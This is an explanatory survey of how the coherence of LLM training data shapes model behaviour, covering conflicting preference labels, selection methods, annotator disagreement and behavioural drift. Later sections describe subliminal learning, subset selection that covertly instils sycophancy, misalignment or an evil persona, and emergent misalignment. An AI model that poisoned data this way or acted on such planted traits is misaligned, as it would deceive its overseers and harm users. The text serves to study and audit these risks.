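A training set is coherent if its examples reflect a consistent standard for what a good response is. A set can have a well-chosen mixture and high scores in every domain but still lack coherence, and so teach the model contradictory lessons. Coherence depends on how examples compare with one another, so a single example cannot have it.

Many scorers use "coherence" for a property of a single response. HelpSteer, a preference dataset, includes coherence ratings, which measure whether a response is clear and flows logically. In *DICS*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure the "intrinsic consistency" of training examples that contain an image. Their score depends on how much the image helps a model predict the response and how much the response helps the model reconstruct the instruction. Because the score only compares parts of the same example, two examples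 can both score highly and still contradict each other.

### Two good answers that disagree

Suppose a pool contains the questions "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and "Is it safe to take ibuprofen while I'm on blood pressure medication?" One response declines to give medical advice and refers the user to a pharmacist. The other explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets less effective, and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. Both are well written and contain nothing false, so a grader could reasonably give each full marks.

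Let p be the probability that the model refuses such a question. The loss on the two examples is then roughly −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.5. The two gradients cancel at that point, so the model refuses about half the time. If both examples had shown the model helping the user, the loss could have fallen close to zero. Training can also lower the loss by using an accidental difference between the prompts, such as the opening words "Can I", and so teach the model a rule that nobody intended.

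Selecting for diversity can make this worse. If the embeddings include the responses as well as the prompts, a refusal and an explanation are further apart than two explanations, so a near-duplicate filter is more likely to keep both. A filter that compares only the prompts would drop one, but it would choose which based on their scores, not the developer's policy on medical questions.

A set of examples is coherent if one sensible rule could have produced all its responses. The responses can still differ with the user's situation. A user who has just swallowed forty tablets, for example, needs to be told to call an ambulance.

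The ibuprofen examples follow conflicting policies on what to refuse. Datasets can also contain preference labels that reward opposite qualities, or responses whose style varies in ways unrelated to the prompts.

### Measuring preference conflict

The simplest preference conflict is the same pair of responses labelled both ways. If Δ is the reward gap between the two responses in the DPO loss, the combined loss for the two labels is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ). This is lowest at Δ = 0, where the model has learned no preference. If three labels out of four favour the same response, the loss is lowest at Δ = log 3, or about 1.1, so the model learns a mild preference for that response.

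Conflicts also arise when annotators judge different qualities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, using UltraFeedback, which includes ratings of every response's helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They call a pair conflicting if the response that is better on one aspect is worse overall, and found such conflicts in nearly 30% of the samples.

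To control the amount of conflict, they took the response with the highest average rating for each prompt and paired it with another response chosen at random. They then labelled one of the two as preferred based on the ratings for a single randomly drawn aspect. By changing how often they drew each aspect, they built three versions of the dataset, with conflict in 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs.

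Their selection measure, preference divergence (PD), estimates whether the other aspects support a pair's label. They compute it as follows:

1. Train a small reward model to predict preferences on each aspect, using 30% of the preference data. In practice, they used one 3-billion-parameter model with a different system prompt for each aspect.
2. For each pair, have the reward models for the other aspects score both responses, and subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's.
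3. Rescale these gaps so that the aspects are comparable, and cap them at −1 and 1.
4. Add up the gaps and reverse the sign:

PD(z) = −Σ_{k′≠k} Δr_{k′}(z)

Here k is the aspect that decided the label of pair z, and Δr_{k′} is the rescaled gap on another aspect k′. If helpfulness decided a pair's label and the gaps on the other three aspects are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the pair's PD is −1.1, which means those aspects mostly agree with the label. Gaps of −0.6, −0.7 and 0.1 would give a PD of 1.2. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative PD. It also corrects for length while training the reward models, which would otherwise favour long responses.

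The method aims for agreement across the dataset, but it scores each sample separately by PD and uses top-k selection, which does not penalise near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, keeping the samples with the most negative PD values minimises both an upper and a lower bound on a loss that weighs the aspects equally. Minimising these bounds doesn't guarantee better responses, so the case for the method depends on its empirical results.

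### Training on conflicting preferences

The main experiments used DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows the model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before preference training, its win rate was 14.0%.

| Training data | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| All pairs, with PD built into the loss | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Random 30% | 19.6 | 18.8 |
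| 30% chosen by agreement with a single reward model | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% with the most negative PD | 26.1 | 24.7 |

More conflict removed most of the benefit of training on all the pairs, but did little harm to the model trained on the selected 30%. The dataset with 20% conflict fits this pattern. On a separate score, 1 means equal to a model trained on UltraFeedback's overall preferences. As conflict rose, training on all the pairs scored 1.08, 1.01 and 0.96 on this measure, while training on the selected pairs scored 1.24, 1.23 and 1.21. (The paper's breakdown by test gives 0.91 instead of 0.96.) Selection and training together took 18.6 GPU-hours, compared with 33.6 for training on all the pairs.

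Conflict can't be the only reason the selected pairs did better. Zhang and colleagues relabelled every pair by its average rating across the aspects, which should remove most of the conflict, but training on all the pairs reached only 22.2%. At the highest conflict level, training on a random 30% of the pairs also beat training on the full dataset, even though a random sample contains about the same share of conflicts.

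The method probably also selects easy pairs. PD is most negative when every other aspect clearly favours the preferred response, so the two responses tend to differ a lot in quality. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that difficulty itself explains why training on a subset can work better than training on the full dataset. They trained models on half of a preference dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and found that leaving out the pairs with the highest loss improved DPO on four models and two datasets. Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain this, because when they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still fell when training reached them. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion one, which suggests that larger models can use harder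 pairs.

They ran the reversal test on a small dataset known for its quality, so wrong labels may matter more in other datasets. Their rule also conflicts with that of Qi and colleagues, who keep the pairs with the smallest reward gaps and therefore the highest losses.

Pairs with strongly positive PD seem harmful. On the dataset with 30% conflict, training on the 30% of pairs with the highest PD scored 0.47, below the 0.64 of the model before preference training. Pairs in the middle were much less harmful. On the dataset with 10% conflict, training on half the pairs scored 1.22 whether they came from the middle or had the most negative PD. Removing the worst conflicts may therefore matter more than finding the pairs with the most agreement.

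### Noise, contrast and size

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares whole preference datasets by the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher, and recommends this check as one way to filter pairs. The check measures agreement with the reward model's standard, which could differ from the developer's.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four datasets on three measures:

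- Scale is how much a reward model improves as the dataset grows.
- Noise invariance is how well its accuracy holds up when a random share of the labels is reversed.
- Information content depends on how different the two responses in a pair are, judged by their embeddings.

A dataset's content mattered more than its size. Just 10,000 examples from the safety dataset SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Pairs with more contrast helped the smallest reward model (350 million parameters) but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

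The noise results seem to count against the importance of coherence. Shen and colleagues report that performance held up until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower figure could be close to chance, since guessing is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean about 55%.

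Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones. If 90% of people prefer a response and a random 30% of labels are reversed, 66% of the labels still favour it. The reward model becomes less confident but still ranks the two responses correctly. Shen and colleagues found this loss of confidence, with reward models' probabilities moving towards 0.5. In the PD experiments, the conflicts came from aspects that can repeatedly favour the same kind of response, such as one that is helpful but less truthful. Errors of that kind don't cancel out as the dataset grows. Shen and colleagues also tested how well reward models rank responses, while the PD experiments tested how well trained models chat.

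### Consistent style

The LIMA team aimed for a uniform tone in the responses it wrote, and *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) investigates which kinds of uniformity help. It distinguishes two elements of style: linguistic form, which covers word choice, sentence structure, punctuation and layout, and instructional surprisal, which is how unexpected the content is, given the instruction. For example, GPT-3.5 reliably suggests a standard algorithm such as merge sort when asked for a sorting algorithm, while people sometimes propose an unusual one.

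To separate consistency of form from consistency of content, Li and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and changed who wrote the responses. In one version, GPT-3.5 rewrote the human responses, which made the form more uniform but kept the content. In another, models answered without seeing the human responses, which made both form and content more uniform. The results below use LIMA's instructions and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Spread is the standard deviation across responses, so lower numbers mean more consistency.

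| Source of the responses | Spread of vocabulary measure | Spread of perplexity | Helpfulness rating | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting the human responses | 18.4 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 16.1 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 13B alone | 14.2 | 0.38 | 3.29 | 6.2 |

The Llama 2 responses had the lowest helpfulness rating but produced the highest win rate, so style seems to matter a lot on this test. Style mattered less in programming, where the tests run the code. Responses from GPT-3.5 alone raised the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 26.6% to 31.0%. Responses from Llama 2 13B were just as uniform but often wrong, and with them the share was 26.4%.

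These versions differ in more than consistency. Text from a language model is also more predictable on average, which may make it easier for another model to learn from. The judge on the chat test was also a language model. A cleaner test would use responses that were uniform in an unusual style.

The selection method, SCAR, trains a ranker to score GPT-3.5's own responses above its rewrites of human responses, and those rewrites above the originals, as long as the responses are good enough. It then keeps the highest-scoring examples in a pool. Like PD, SCAR scores each sample separately, and the selected set is consistent because every example resembles the same fixed style. OLMo-7B had a win rate of 5.6% when trained on 5,000 examples that SCAR chose from about 320,000, compared with 3.9% for the official version trained on all of them. When a single model had written every response in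 the pool, SCAR's lead over other methods was usually only one to three points. SCAR can also select duplicates if the pool contains them.

Newer work on reasoning models examines whether the data match the style of the model being trained. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's correct solutions lowered its score on graduate-level science questions by 5.11%, while training on solutions written partly in its own style raised the score by 2.72%. Showing the stronger model an example of the desired style did not prevent the drop. *Weasel* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, keeps the expert's actions but has the model write its own reasoning for them. *TraceForge* (2026) similarly keeps a strong model's answer and generates new reasoning in the style of the student's model family. Rewriting makes a dataset both more uniform and more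 familiar to the model, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Rewriting also keeps good content that a style filter would discard.

### Keeping to a written standard

Deciding whether to answer the ibuprofen question requires a policy, which a uniform style does not provide. Developers often write their policies as lists of principles, but principles can conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. "Be accurate", "refer to experts" and "reduce patient anxiety" are all reasonable principles, but the best response depends on which one the annotator puts first.

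One study sorts preference pairs by what a set of principles implies about them. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different responses. Otherwise the principles are indifferent. When GPT-4o applied 21 principles to two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts. Where there was a consensus, human annotators had gone against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

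Neither dataset was built on those 21 principles, so these figures don't show that annotators broke their instructions. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus came from its own judgements.

Buyl and colleagues also measure how often the labels favor one principle over another when the two conflict. If the labels favor "be helpful" over "refer to experts" in 95 of 100 such pairs, a model can learn a clear priority from the dataset. If they favor it in only 50, the labels may be arbitrary, or the right choice may depend on details of each request. A developer would have to read some of the pairs to find out which.

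Early accounts from laboratories describe a fairly loose link between standards and data. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. OpenAI chose its annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. When Anthropic later trained on written principles, the model applied one principle each time it revised a response or compared two. If it drew "be helpful" for one ibuprofen question and "refer to experts" for the other, it could produce the contradictory examples while following the principle it drew each time.

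More recent developers have enforced narrower rules. The Olmo 3 team, for example, filtered out mentions of other developers' models. For sales scripts on Taobao Live, Zhang and colleagues defined four criteria (truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness and linguistic style) and had a language model label 30,000 pairs, each on one criterion. A model trained on the half with the most negative PD scored 1.53 against the starting model, compared with 1.33 for a model trained on all the pairs.

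A more detailed specification doesn't automatically produce coherent data. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but is likely to create more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided. For the ibuprofen questions, a developer could decide that the model should explain common drug interactions and say when to see a pharmacist. They could then use embeddings to find similar prompts with different decisions, and rewrite the responses that break the rule. It would be best to do this before removing near-duplicates, because that step can delete one side of a contradiction without anyone noticing.

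### Varied prompts, one standard

Maximizing coherence alone would eliminate diversity, because the most coherent set would repeat one example. The usual solution is to vary the prompts and answer them all by the same standard. Diversity then comes mostly from the prompts, and coherence comes from how the responses relate to them. SCAR's selections roughly fit this pattern, since the vocabulary of the responses became less varied while the instructions lost only a little variety.

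*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to individual examples. It words each example's prompt in several ways, and the methods that compare the model's outputs across wordings require every wording to have the same target response. For the ibuprofen questions, this would mean keeping both wordings and giving them the same answer, which top-k selection cannot require.

Selecting examples for consistency works less well when the responses should vary. Requests for poems shouldn't all produce poems of the same form, and a legal question needs a different format from a joke. A selector that favours one style may penalise useful variety as inconsistency. A selector that favours examples that agree on when to help can also change how often the model refuses.

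### When people disagree about values

Selecting for agreement assumes that disagreement is a fault in the data. According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), methods that treat disagreement as noise assume that it hides one true answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question about arithmetic but doubtful for one about religion, humour or the point at which a joke becomes an insult.

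If 30% of annotators disagree with the rest on some subject, a majority vote on each pair can leave their view out of the labels entirely. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes earlier work showing that the majority may be systematically wrong about offensive statements when few annotators belong to the group that the statements target. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, makes a similar criticism of majority votes on toxicity and safety. Keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees removes the contested subjects from the training set, so the model's behaviour on them depends on pretraining and on what it generalises from easier cases.

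Some datasets collect disagreement on purpose. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries ranked responses by their own values instead of following a set of rules. A selector that kept only the pairs matching the majority would discard much of what the dataset was meant to record.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how removing disagreement between raters affects the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses to prompts related to gender. People who rated the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time, though this counts differences as small as a 4 versus a 5. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

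| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative. The poor result from requiring full agreement is weak evidence for this, because people agreed on so few responses that the training set was probably much smaller. Averaging the ratings also worked about as well as keeping them all, although an average hides who disagreed. The experiment does show that majority votes can discard information that helps reduce toxicity, but not whether the models represented minority views any better.

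Defenders of coherence can reply that much disagreement is error. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example in which the task was to output a single number. The response labelled as better gave the right number but then continued with a long series of unrelated and partly wrong problems, so a difference in values doesn't explain the label. *RE-PO* estimates how likely each label is to be right and gives doubtful ones less weight, about 0.04 in this case. But a method that learns from the majority can also give less weight to sincere minority views. Zhang and colleagues attribute conflicts between aspects mainly to poor data, but they built their test datasets by using different aspects to decide the labels, so some of those conflicts were probably real trade-offs.

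A second reply is that a model has to respond somehow, even when people disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares the problem to a court, which issues a binding ruling by majority vote and records the dissenting opinions. A developer can train on one decision and publish every annotator's label. Others can then challenge the decision, but a model trained only on that decision doesn't learn that the annotators disagreed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diversity can reduce several acceptable responses to a single target.

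Pooling labels from several annotators can produce contradictory preferences even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no overall ranking fits all three majorities. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that when preferences form a cycle like this, repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make it swing between responses without settling, if the updates are large enough.

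A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by making the standard depend on context. On a contested moral question, the rule might be to set out the main positions fairly, and every example could follow it without taking a side. Where users want different things, the developer can specify in the prompt whose preferences apply, so that different groups' labels no longer conflict. Members of the same group would still often disagree. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement about toxicity among women, among men, and within each political and ethnic group they compared. Either approach is easier if the dataset records who gave each label, because a developer can't tell from pooled labels alone whether two people held different values or one of them made a mistake.

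## Traits that a set teaches and no single example shows

A set of examples can follow one policy throughout and still teach the model a habit that nobody chose. Suppose half the responses in a pool begin by agreeing with something the user has assumed, and a selector takes 10,000 examples in which 52% do. Both kinds of response can be good, and someone who reads twenty examples from either the pool or the selection will see about ten of each kind. But a random draw of 10,000 would contain about 5,000 responses that begin by agreeing, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the 5,200 in the full selection is four standard deviations above the expected number.

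Training adds up weak tendencies in a similar way. Suppose each example pushes the model towards flattery or away from it, and the pushes average 0.05 towards flattery with a standard deviation of 1. About 48% of the examples then push away from flattery, and no single example is a useful guide to the average. Across 10,000 examples, the expected total is 500 towards flattery, with a standard deviation of only about 100.

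Behavioural drift is a change in traits such as refusal, length or flattery that results from which examples the developer selected. It doesn't require examples to interact, because their small effects on the trait add up. People and graders miss the trait because they inspect examples one at a time, and in a single example it is much smaller than the ordinary variation between examples. Top-k selection would easily find the flattering examples if its score measured flattery.

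### Similar accuracy, different refusals

Zeng and colleagues tested whether ordinary selectors cause behavioural drift. Their pool had about 300,000 examples, covering general instructions, reasoning, code, safety and requests for advice. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions, without preference training. Each selector scored candidates during training and kept the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed number of tokens, so favouring long responses did not give the model more text to train on. The number of updates and the other settings were the same for every selector, and each ran with three random seeds.

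The table shows results for a budget of 10% of the pool. Sycophancy errors are cases where the model goes along with a false premise or a leading opinion. The last row gives the results for a selector that Zeng and colleagues designed to limit drift.

| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Sycophancy errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
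| Random choice | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| Highest quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| Alignment-aware | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 25.2 |

The quality-based and loss-based selectors differ by 0.8 points in task score but by 8.2 points in how often the model refuses harmful requests. Compared with random choice, selecting for quality made the model more cautious, so it refused more harmful requests but also 50% more harmless ones. Selecting for high loss made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than random choice did.

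Two sets of examples can lead to similar task scores but teach the model different traits. For example, they can improve it equally on mathematics and code while their average gradients push its refusals in opposite directions.

### Enrichment ratios

To find out where the drift came from, Zeng and colleagues labelled the examples in the pool by attributes such as length and whether the response contains a refusal. For each attribute, they divided its share of the chosen set by its share of the pool to get an enrichment ratio. If refusals make up 10% of the pool and 14.7% of the chosen set, the ratio is 1.47.

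| Attribute of the response | Highest loss | Highest quality | Diversity | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Refusal | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

A quality scorer that rates thorough, careful responses highly will tend to select long responses and refusals, even if each score is reasonable. Before using a set, a developer can calculate the share of each without training a model.

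Zeng and colleagues conclude that the mixture of attributes predicts the direction of the drift, and their results are consistent with this for most of the behaviours. The four selectors rank in the same order by their share of long answers as by the length of the trained models' answers. The rankings also match for premise agreement in the data and sycophancy errors in the trained models, and for refusals in the data and the trained models' refusals of harmless requests.

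The prediction fails for harmful requests. The loss-based selector chose 25% more refusals than the pool's share, yet the model trained on its selection refused fewer harmful requests than the model trained on random examples. One possible reason is that the ratio counts all refusals equally, whatever the request. A set can contain many refusals of borderline requests and few of dangerous ones, so a developer who cares about which requests the model refuses should compute separate ratios for harmful and harmless prompts.

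### Penalising shifts in behaviour

Alignment-aware selection (AAS) keeps a per-sample score but adds a penalty when the attributes of the chosen set differ from those of the pool. It looks for the set S that maximises

Σ s(x) + λ c(S) − ρ ‖μ(S) − μ(pool)‖²

where s(x) is the ordinary score of example x, c(S) rewards coverage, and μ is the list of attribute shares. The numbers λ and ρ set the weight of the last two terms. With ρ at zero there is no penalty, and a very large ρ forces the set to match the pool.

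The method adds one example at a time and adjusts each candidate's score as it goes. If 10% of the examples in the pool are refusals, the method lowers a refusal's score when refusals make up 15% of the set so far and raises it when they make up only 5%.

In the experiment, AAS kept nearly all of the quality selector's gain in task score (71.4 against 71.6), while the model's refusals, response length and sycophancy stayed close to those of the model trained on random examples. Balancing topics was not enough, since it lowered the quality selector's drift in length only from 12.3 to 10.8 on the paper's measure. Balancing style lowered it to 4.4, and the full method lowered it to 3.1.

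AAS uses the pool as its standard, so if the pool's responses are too flattering, the chosen set will be about equally flattering. A developer could replace μ(pool) with a preferred mixture, but would have to decide on that mixture. The penalty also covers only attributes that someone thought to label.

### A drift figure smaller than the noise

Zeng and colleagues sum up each selector's drift in a single number. For each of eight behaviours, they take the difference d_j from random selection and divide it by σ_j, the standard deviation of that behaviour when random selection runs with different seeds. Leaving out optional weights, the drift is

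D = √( Σ_j (d_j / σ_j)² )

At the 10% budget, D is 0.42 for the loss-based selector, 0.36 for the quality-based one, 0.19 for diversity and 0.13 for AAS. Drift is greater at smaller budgets, as expected, because a small selection can differ more from the pool. But D is between 0.10 and 0.57 for every non-random selector across all budgets.

These values fit poorly with the claim of clear shifts, because D is measured in units of seed noise. Taken literally, a D of 0.36 means no behaviour moved by more than 0.36 standard deviations. The quality selector raised refusals of harmful requests by 3.9 points, so the standard deviation between seeds would have to be almost 11 points. The 8.2-point gap between the two selectors would then be less than one standard deviation. Chance alone should also produce larger values than these. If two identical selectors were each averaged over three independent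 runs, D would typically be about 2.3.

The published figures may be on a different scale from the formula, in which case the shifts could still be real. The paper's main table gives the variation between seeds only for task scores, where it is half a point or less. Zeng and colleagues advise relying on the order of the selectors rather than the absolute values, and the order was the same with three kinds of judge. The 8.2-point gap is plausible but will remain uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with more seeds and reports the variation in refusals.

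### Owls in lists of numbers

Readers can at least detect length and refusals by counting them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that data can carry traits that readers cannot see in it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that followed a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the original model, on those outputs. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although its training data contained only numbers.

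The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the data was code or mathematical reasoning. It also happened with misalignment. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

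A quality filter would have passed these examples. Cloud and colleagues prompted language models to classify them and, separately, showed a model many examples in its prompt, but neither method reliably detected the traits. They also read many of the examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the data carried patterns specific to one model rather than meaning that any reader could recover. Consistent with this, a theorem in the paper shows that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

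Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The rank determines how many parameters LoRA adds. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the effect across the whole range of ranks when the training settings suit each rank. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) strengthened the effect without LoRA by training only the table that converts the student's tokens into numbers. Two Llama models that had shown almost no effect under the standard procedure then acquired the teacher's preference. Whether a set teaches a hidden trait therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

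### Hidden effects in ordinary preference data

In subliminal learning, a biased teacher model writes the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that selecting existing examples can be enough to teach a trait. They chose subsets of ordinary preference datasets with a target behaviour in mind and removed the examples related to it. Training on a subset that contained only English made a model answer in another language. Other subsets made models favour a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. They found that the same subset could have its effect on models with different architectures, which makes selection a more general risk than lists of numbers written by one model.

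Their explanation is the additive one. They represent each example by a list of numbers x_i and the target behaviour by a direction v. The total push towards the behaviour is then

⟨v, Σ x_i⟩ = Σ ⟨v, x_i⟩

which is a sum of separate contributions with no interaction terms. Most examples have nothing to do with the behaviour in meaning, but nearly all of them lean slightly towards it or away from it. A subset made up of examples that lean the same way can shift the model a long way.

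In lecture notes with the same title, Syla and Li (2026) explain that this account assumes that the probability a model gives to a response depends roughly linearly on the instruction and the example, and that fine-tuning leaves the examples' own representations mostly unchanged. The second assumption is a working hypothesis, but earlier measurements support the first, since about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the structure in the models tested.

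Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different dataset. They took two subsets of 25,000 from 740,000 preference pairs, one chosen to increase sycophancy and the other to increase misalignment. They trained five models on each subset with DPO, four of them unrelated to the model that guided the selection. Training on a chosen subset increased the target trait more than training on a random subset. Each subset was about 3% of the pool, and a developer who keeps half of a pool can shift a trait much less.

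These researchers were aiming for particular traits. A developer who selects for quality isn't, but a quality score can still favour examples that lean towards some trait. Somebody can do this on purpose, but how often and how strongly it happens by accident is much less certain.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Facts that are harmless one at a time can also point to a particular person when taken together. Earlier work had produced surprising changes of persona by fine-tuning, and Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced one without any training (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). They put harmless facts from Adolf Hitler's biography, written as questions and answers, into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53.

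The change followed an S-shaped curve, as one would expect if each fact counts as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the odds of one persona start at 1 to 1,000 and each fact doubles them. The probability of that persona is then about 3% after five facts, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The behaviour changes suddenly even though each fact adds the same amount of evidence on a logarithmic scale.

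Facts like these are complementary, unlike the examples in the additive account. Someone who tested each fact separately would measure almost no effect and badly underestimate the effect of all ten together.

The combination of examples matters as well as their number. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used up to 32 biographical facts to evoke historical figures without naming them, and the model took on the persona more strongly as the number of facts grew. They also measured how strongly the model's internal activations represented statements as true. With the biographical facts, the activations represented false beliefs from the person's own era as less false than other false statements on the same topics. Neutral facts of the same length, or facts shuffled in from other people's lives, did not have this effect.

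Prompting, however, mostly changed what the model said and had little effect on which statements its activations marked as true. Fine-tuning on 300 responses written in character had a similarly small effect. The effect was larger for training that causes emergent misalignment, where a model learns bad behaviour on one narrow subject and then behaves badly on many others. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the internal scores so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Role-play training raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

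In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A per-sample check for security flaws could catch those examples, but it would not reveal that training on them also changes a model's advice about everyday life.

### Finding the instruction behind a dataset

If reading examples doesn't reveal a trait, an auditor can look for a short description of what the whole set teaches. Hu and colleagues do this with SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which searches for the instruction under which a model would be most likely to produce the data. For prompts x and responses y, it looks for the instruction s that minimises the average of

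−log p(y | x, s)

while the model's parameters stay fixed. If a model wrote the responses under some hidden instruction, no other instruction can predict them better on average, because the best predictor of data is the process that generated it. The proof assumes unlimited data and no filtering, so in practice it offers a reason to try the method but no guarantee.

There are far too many possible instructions to test them all, so SALVE works in three steps:

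1. Place 128 adjustable vectors where the instruction would normally go, and use gradient descent to find the values that best predict the dataset. The result works as an instruction but isn't made of words.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its instruction in words. It sometimes answers with something generic, such as that it is a helpful assistant.
3. Build up the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, have the model suggest 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, measure how well each extended draft predicts 256 examples from the dataset, and keep the best four.

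Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on lists of numbers from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. The table compares SALVE with some alternatives, and its last column shows how often a model given the instruction named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

| Instruction | Average loss on the data | Runs that named the animal | Animal named as favourite |
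|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's real instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Steps 1 and 2, keeping the best of many attempts | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also asks the model | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA, a gradient search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| OPRO, where GPT-5.4-mini proposes instructions | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
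| No instruction | 0.523 | – | 4% |

Most of the success comes from asking the model to put the learned vectors into words, since the sentence-by-sentence search adds little on this test. A low loss does not guarantee that an auditor can use the instructions. GBDA predicted the data almost as well as LARGO did, but its instructions were gibberish.

SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that did not change the student. An auditor who finds a trait this way knows that the data contain it, but not whether a particular training run will pass it on. The finding can still be a useful early warning, because a change in the training procedure can be enough to make the student learn the trait.

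### SALVE on preference data

The test on preference data is closer to what a developer would face. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on the subsets chosen for sycophancy and misalignment, using the DPO loss instead of the ordinary one, with three runs for each of the five models. A language model auditor read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training might change behaviour. A second model checked whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs gave an instruction from which the auditor could usually identify the trait. Instructions recovered from random subsets almost always scored near zero.

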